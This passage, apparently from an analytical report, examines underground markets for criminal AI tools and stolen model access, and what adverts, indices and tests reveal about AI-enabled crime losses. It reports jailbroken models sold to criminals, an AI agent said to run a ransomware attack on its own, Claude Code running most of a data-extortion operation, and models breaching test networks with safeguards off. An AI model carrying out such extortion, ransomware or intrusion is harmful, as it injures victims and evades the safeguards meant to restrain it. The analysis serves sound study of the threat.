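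Dupont and colleagues suggest that police could flood the markets with bogus AI products to destroy buyers' trust. Franklin and colleagues proposed a similar plan in 2007 to create a lemon market deliberately, but Dupont and colleagues cite neither that paper nor Herley and Florêncio's. Herley and Florêncio responded to the 2007 plan that criminals were already doing this to each other, and their response seems to apply to the newer proposal too.

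### Accounts for mainstream models

Criminals also sell access to mainstream models. In a thread that Dupont and colleagues quote, a seller on Exploit.in offered Google accounts with an AI subscription worth $250 a month for $80 each. That is a 68% discount, compared with more than 99% for some stolen cards. The smaller discount makes sense if the accounts work, because the buyer can use one immediately and doesn't need a cashier to turn it into money.

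Rapid7 considers the trade in stolen access to AI models important and underappreciated. Criminals sell logins and API keys, the codes that let a program use a model through the owner's account. Either can give the buyer a more capable model than most criminal chatbots offer, at the owner's expense.

Here the lemons problem is mainly about access to the model, not the model's quality. A buyer can easily find out what Claude or ChatGPT can do, but he can't find out in advance whether the login will work, how many other people have bought it, or how soon the owner or the AI company will shut him out. Exclusive access matters again, because everyone who shares an account draws on the same usage limit. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen a notable increase in obvious scams, generally by people who pretend to resell access to Claude or upgrades to its "max" plan. Their victims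 get nothing, but a buyer who finds an honest seller gets a model whose abilities are well known, so the unreliable adverts are no reason to doubt what the models can do.

### Signs of growth in 2026

According to CSO Online, the security company Halcyon counted 38 posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, across Telegram channels, 20 dark-web forums and five underground markets. In an article for Thrive, an analyst calls this a market forming in real time and gives almost the same numbers, so the two accounts probably rest on the same data.

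Counting posts measures advertising, and adverts can stay up after the products stop working. By March 2024, 24 of the 25 adverts that Lin and colleagues had collected were still up, but only four of the nine services they had obtained still worked. The growth in advertising is probably real, since Hughes and colleagues also saw more requests and offers for AI-related services after January 2026. It is harder to know how many of the new adverts are for working products.

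Rapid7 makes the fullest case that some of these services are useful to criminals, especially for fraud and for writing convincing messages. It acknowledges that many are short-lived or deceptive and that others are public models sold at inflated prices, but maintains that demand is real. The most expensive professional systems can cost thousands of dollars, and their customers are paying for a reliable operator and for connections to other criminal tools, such as phishing kits. We might expect less cheating at that level, because an operator with regular customers has more to lose. But Rapid7 gives no sales figures or test results, and it sells protection against these threats.

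Other industry accounts suggest that the trade is mainly in access to existing models. SC Media's *AI hacking tools sold on dark web* reports that researchers at Palo Alto Networks found custom, jailbroken and open-source models on sale, including a new commercial version of WormGPT. ReliaQuest, another security company, says the market focuses on selling access rather than developing new technology, since most criminals could not afford to build a capable model. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, a Halcyon executive describes marketplaces selling jailbroken and homegrown models. An analyst at the security company Expel adds that hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models take considerable expertise and computing power to run.

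Tools for defeating the online checks that banks and other companies use to confirm a new customer's identity may be the most likely to work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* describes one with a claimed 92% success rate that is so well known that criminals are apparently looking for pirated copies. The success rate is only a claim, but people don't usually pirate software they think is useless. A buyer can also tell quickly whether the tool gets him through a check, though it is harder to tell whether a pirated copy has a backdoor.

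## What market activity shows about losses and AI uplift

### Asking prices and income

In its 2008 report on the chat channels, Symantec also added up the asking prices of everything it had seen on offer, which came to $276 million, including $163 million for credit cards. It then assumed that criminals would take $350 from each card, the median loss in the Federal Trade Commission survey, and put the cards' potential value at $5.3 billion.

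Herley and Florêncio found several faults in Symantec's total. Symantec had no data on how many of the cards anyone bought. It counted the worthless cards that rippers were offering, and the sellers who asked the most and sold the least had the largest effect on the total. Counting a loss of $350 a card also assumes that banks stop no fraud and that sellers give away more than 95% of what their goods are worth. The total has another weakness that the paper doesn't mention. At $350 each, $5.3 billion represents about 15 million cards, but Symantec reported finding only 44,752 card numbers and other pieces of personal data that year, so it relied on sellers' claims for nearly all of the cards.

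Herley and Florêncio's own estimate starts from the $163 million. They assumed that buyers bought a quarter of the cards, spending about $41 million, and doubled their money. That gives $82 million in fraud, about 1/65 of Symantec's figure.

The assumption that a quarter of the cards sold is a guess, although Herley and Florêncio thought it was generous. Even if every card had sold, the same method would give $326 million, only a sixteenth of $5.3 billion. Most of the difference comes from valuing cards by their asking price instead of by a typical victim's loss. The method also assumes that buyers did no better than double their money. If they made five times what they spent, the fraud on a quarter of the cards would come to about $204 million. The estimate leaves out cards that thieves used themselves or sold in private.

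Researchers who infiltrated the Storm botnet were able to count sales from spam. They followed a campaign of 350 million emails over 26 days and recorded 28 purchases worth $2,731.88 in total. At the commonly quoted price of $80 per million emails, the campaign would have cost $28,000, ten times what it brought in. Herley and Florêncio say that it would have earned $8.75 billion if every email had led to a sale, which is what Symantec's method assumes about cards. (At the actual average of about $100 a purchase, the figure should be $35 billion.) The comparison shows that a count of offers can reveal little about income, though it exaggerates the problem, because most people who receive spam have no interest in it, while people in the channels had come there to trade.

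Herley and Florêncio also compare the stolen-data trade to the Klondike gold rush. More than 100,000 people set out, and fewer than 4,000 found any gold. The prospectors spent an average of $1,000 each, or over $100 million in total, to extract gold worth about $50 million. Merchants in Seattle sold them more than $25 million worth of goods. A criminal AI service could likewise do well even if its customers lost money overall, so even genuine sales figures would mainly reflect what those customers hoped to earn.

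### Harm without profit

A crime that earns little can still do harm. The spammers gained $2,731.88, but other people had to carry, store and filter 350 million emails. Economists call this cost an externality because it falls on others and is not part of the criminal's gain.

Herley and Florêncio illustrate this with two hypothetical phishers. One obtains 100 logins from every million emails that reach an inbox, and the other obtains one. The first steals far more, but both impose similar costs on everyone else. Banks have to answer customers' calls, teach them to recognise fakes and pay for stronger login checks, however little the phishers earn. Since the lower tier is larger, Herley and Florêncio think it probably accounts for most of these indirect costs, though they did not measure them. The comparison works better for filtering, which depends on the volume of email, than for lost trust,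 which probably also depends on how many victims lose money.

The same reasoning should apply to AI, although the paper doesn't discuss it. If chatbots lead thousands of novices to send phishing emails and hardly any of them make money, everyone else still has to pay for the filtering.

Herley and Florêncio use research on drug gangs to explain why people persist in cybercrime that pays so badly. Junior dealers in these gangs accept low pay and high risk for a small chance of a large reward, and newcomers who overestimate that chance are more likely to join. Herley and Florêncio blame security companies and researchers for some of this optimism, saying they "actively and energetically recruit their own opponents" by repeating unverified claims of easy riches. Accurate figures might persuade some cybercriminals to give up, which would hurt only the rippers who prey on them.

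This is plausible, but the paper has no evidence that published estimates drew anyone into crime. Publicity about criminal AI tools could have a similar effect. WormGPT, for example, stayed famous long after the original tool shut down.

### Two claims from 2026

Claims about AI crime often rest on counts of activity too. TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026) puts criminal adoption of AI at 54 out of 100, up from 28 in 2024. TRM Labs sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools to police forces and financial institutions. It scored scams, hacking, ransomware and drug markets on how common AI is in each, how many stages of the crime involve it and how advanced the use is. Where it could not measure these directly, it used its experts' judgment.

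If the scores are right, criminals are using AI more widely and in more sophisticated ways. That doesn't mean that twice as many criminals use it or that they earn more. The index does not measure income or losses, so a gang that adds a chatbot to a failing scam could raise the score as much as one that adds it to a profitable scam.

TRM Labs' figures on scam reports are closer to raw data. References to AI in these reports have grown about 25-fold since 2022, but around half of the increase came from victims who had used tools such as ChatGPT to research a scam. Excluding those reports, the growth is about 13-fold. That figure still includes scams that only use AI as bait, such as fake AI trading bots, which may involve no AI at all. The count also started very low, because ChatGPT only came out in November 2022. But many victims never learn that scammers used AI against them, so the count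 misses some cases.

Ransomware fits the 2009 argument well. TRM Labs found 21% more active groups in 2025 than in 2024, possibly because of AI tools, but total ransom payments were roughly flat or down. If payments were flat, the average group earned about a sixth less.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency with no product to sell, also says AI-driven attacks have risen markedly since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency was referring to incidents, reported by organisations in several sectors, in which attackers used AI agents built for legitimate security testing. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools in a breach at the European Commission in October. The article doesn't quantify the rise or estimate losses.

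If the NCSC is right, AI is already giving some attackers uplift, mainly in speed and scale. It said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and the tools contained nothing a typical attacker could not already get. It still described "an uplift in capability", because the agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

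More AI-assisted attacks need not mean more attacks overall. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Both reports could be true if existing attackers were switching to AI, or if the extra attacks were still few compared with the extra flaws. The NCSC also said that the agents are noisy and easy to detect, so attacks that use them may be easier to count than others.

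### Crime outside the market

The lemons argument is about trade between strangers, and much serious crime involves no such trade. Herley and Florêncio describe the upper tier's activities as "largely invisible" and think these activities probably account for most losses. A gang that steals data and cashes it out itself doesn't need to advertise, so even a perfect record of the open market would contain almost nothing about it.

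Cryptocurrency theft shows how concentrated losses can be. TRM Labs recorded 201 hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, but roughly eight of them (about 4%) accounted for 75% of the stolen money. TRM Labs attributes about $600 million, 61% of the total, to groups linked to North Korea, nearly all of it from two operations in April. Both began by deceiving people. TRM Labs thinks AI may be making that kind of deception cheaper and more successful, but says nobody has shown that AI wrote the code used in the year's largest thefts.

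AI could also reduce trade without reducing crime. A criminal who once had to buy a phishing kit may be able to make one with a language model and so avoid the ripper tax. The 2009 paper does not make this point, which is inferred from its argument.

If a kit costs p and a share q of sellers are rippers, a buyer who keeps trying will spend p/(1 − q) on average to get one that works. With q at 80%, that is five times the advertised price, so he would save money by making the kit himself even if it cost him three or four times that price.

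The inference works best for code and text. A language model can't produce a genuine stolen bank login or provide a trustworthy person to launder money. Cash-out offers like these earned by far the most on the dark-web markets that van Wegberg and colleagues studied. A beginner who can't judge a kit he bought may be no better at judging one a model wrote for him. But if many criminals switch from buying tools to making them with AI, adverts and sales could fall while crime rises.

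Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model to explain how language models could change which attacks are worth making:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

Exploits have been expensive to develop, so criminals have preferred software with millions of users and treated every victim the same way. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper. Suppose an attacker could make $5 from each of 10,000 users, or $50,000. If the exploit costs $100,000 to develop, he will leave the program alone, but if AI cuts the cost to $20,000, he can make $30,000. Carlini and colleagues argue that AI can also raise the profit from each victim, because a model can search stolen files and work out what each victim would pay to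 protect.

To test this, they gave language models half a million emails from Enron, the failed American energy company, as a stand-in for stolen data. A model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of what it flagged was correct. A conventional search tool found about half as many, with just under 70% correct. The models cost roughly $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. They calculated that the extra expense would pay off if each password was worth more than $0.40. A model also found information that could be used for blackmail, including an executive's affair.

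Carlini and colleagues have in mind capable groups with their own resources, so distrust between strangers would do little to hold these attackers back. The experiment shows that AI can make the search for passwords more productive. However, Herley and Florêncio's main point about stolen logins was that they are easy to acquire but hard to turn into cash, so a criminal's income still depends on what he can do with the passwords he finds.

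### Tests, attacks and losses

Carlini and colleagues thought that the models of 2025 were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and so would do little for the most sophisticated attackers. More recent tests have made that judgment out of date. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results for two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in without human help in every completed run, even though AISI had not planted a way in for them to find. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

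Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429. AISI had spent five months building the test network with a security firm, and the NCSC had reviewed its design.

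The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team may matter a good deal, because the NCSC says the agents that attackers use now are easy to detect.

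Real networks may also be less secure than Zero Energy. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, in security tests in the summer of 2026, AI models made by four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) got through to real systems, mostly by basic means. Tests on real software and hardware have also found large gains, though with less complete success. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category.

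Distrust between criminals does not affect these results, because the testers used the models themselves. Distrust could still make buying access to such a model harder for criminals, but the NCSC says attackers already use cheap open models and illegal resellers of access, so distrust evidently does not stop all of them.

There is less evidence of criminal use. TRM Labs describes a case that Anthropic documented in 2025, in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran almost all of a data-extortion operation against at least 17 organisations. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. This is much better evidence than an advert because the targets were real and the report came from the company whose model the criminals used. It also shows that criminals could use a mainstream model for serious crime, without a specialised criminal chatbot. But ransom demands don't measure losses, and TRM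 Labs does not say how much the victims paid.

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig disclosed what it called the first documented ransomware attack by an AI agent acting on its own. The agent, JadePuffer, carried out the technical work through to encrypting the victim's data. TRM Labs points out that the operation had no reliable way for a victim to pay. An attack like this can do serious damage while earning the attacker nothing, like the unsuccessful phisher in the 2009 paper.

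Financial losses caused by AI are harder to estimate. TRM Labs reports that by August 2026, the year's losses from deepfake scams, which use fabricated video or audio of a person, were already more than three and a half times the total for 2025. It also found that reported AI-scam losses rose 400-fold between the first and second quarters of 2026, but warns that this increase reflects a very small base and one unusually large report.

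The FBI has much larger loss figures for "pig butchering", in which a scammer spends weeks winning a victim's trust before persuading him to put money into a fake investment. Victims reported losing $5.8 billion to these scams in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2025. TRM Labs calls this the clearest example of a scam that uses AI to grow. Reported losses are better evidence of harm than any count of adverts, but these totals cover scams both with and without AI. AI may have caused some of the $1.4 billion increase, but so might more scammers or more complete reporting. To separate these causes, we would need to compare scams that used AI with similar ones that did not, and neither the FBI totals nor TRM Labs' counts include that comparison.
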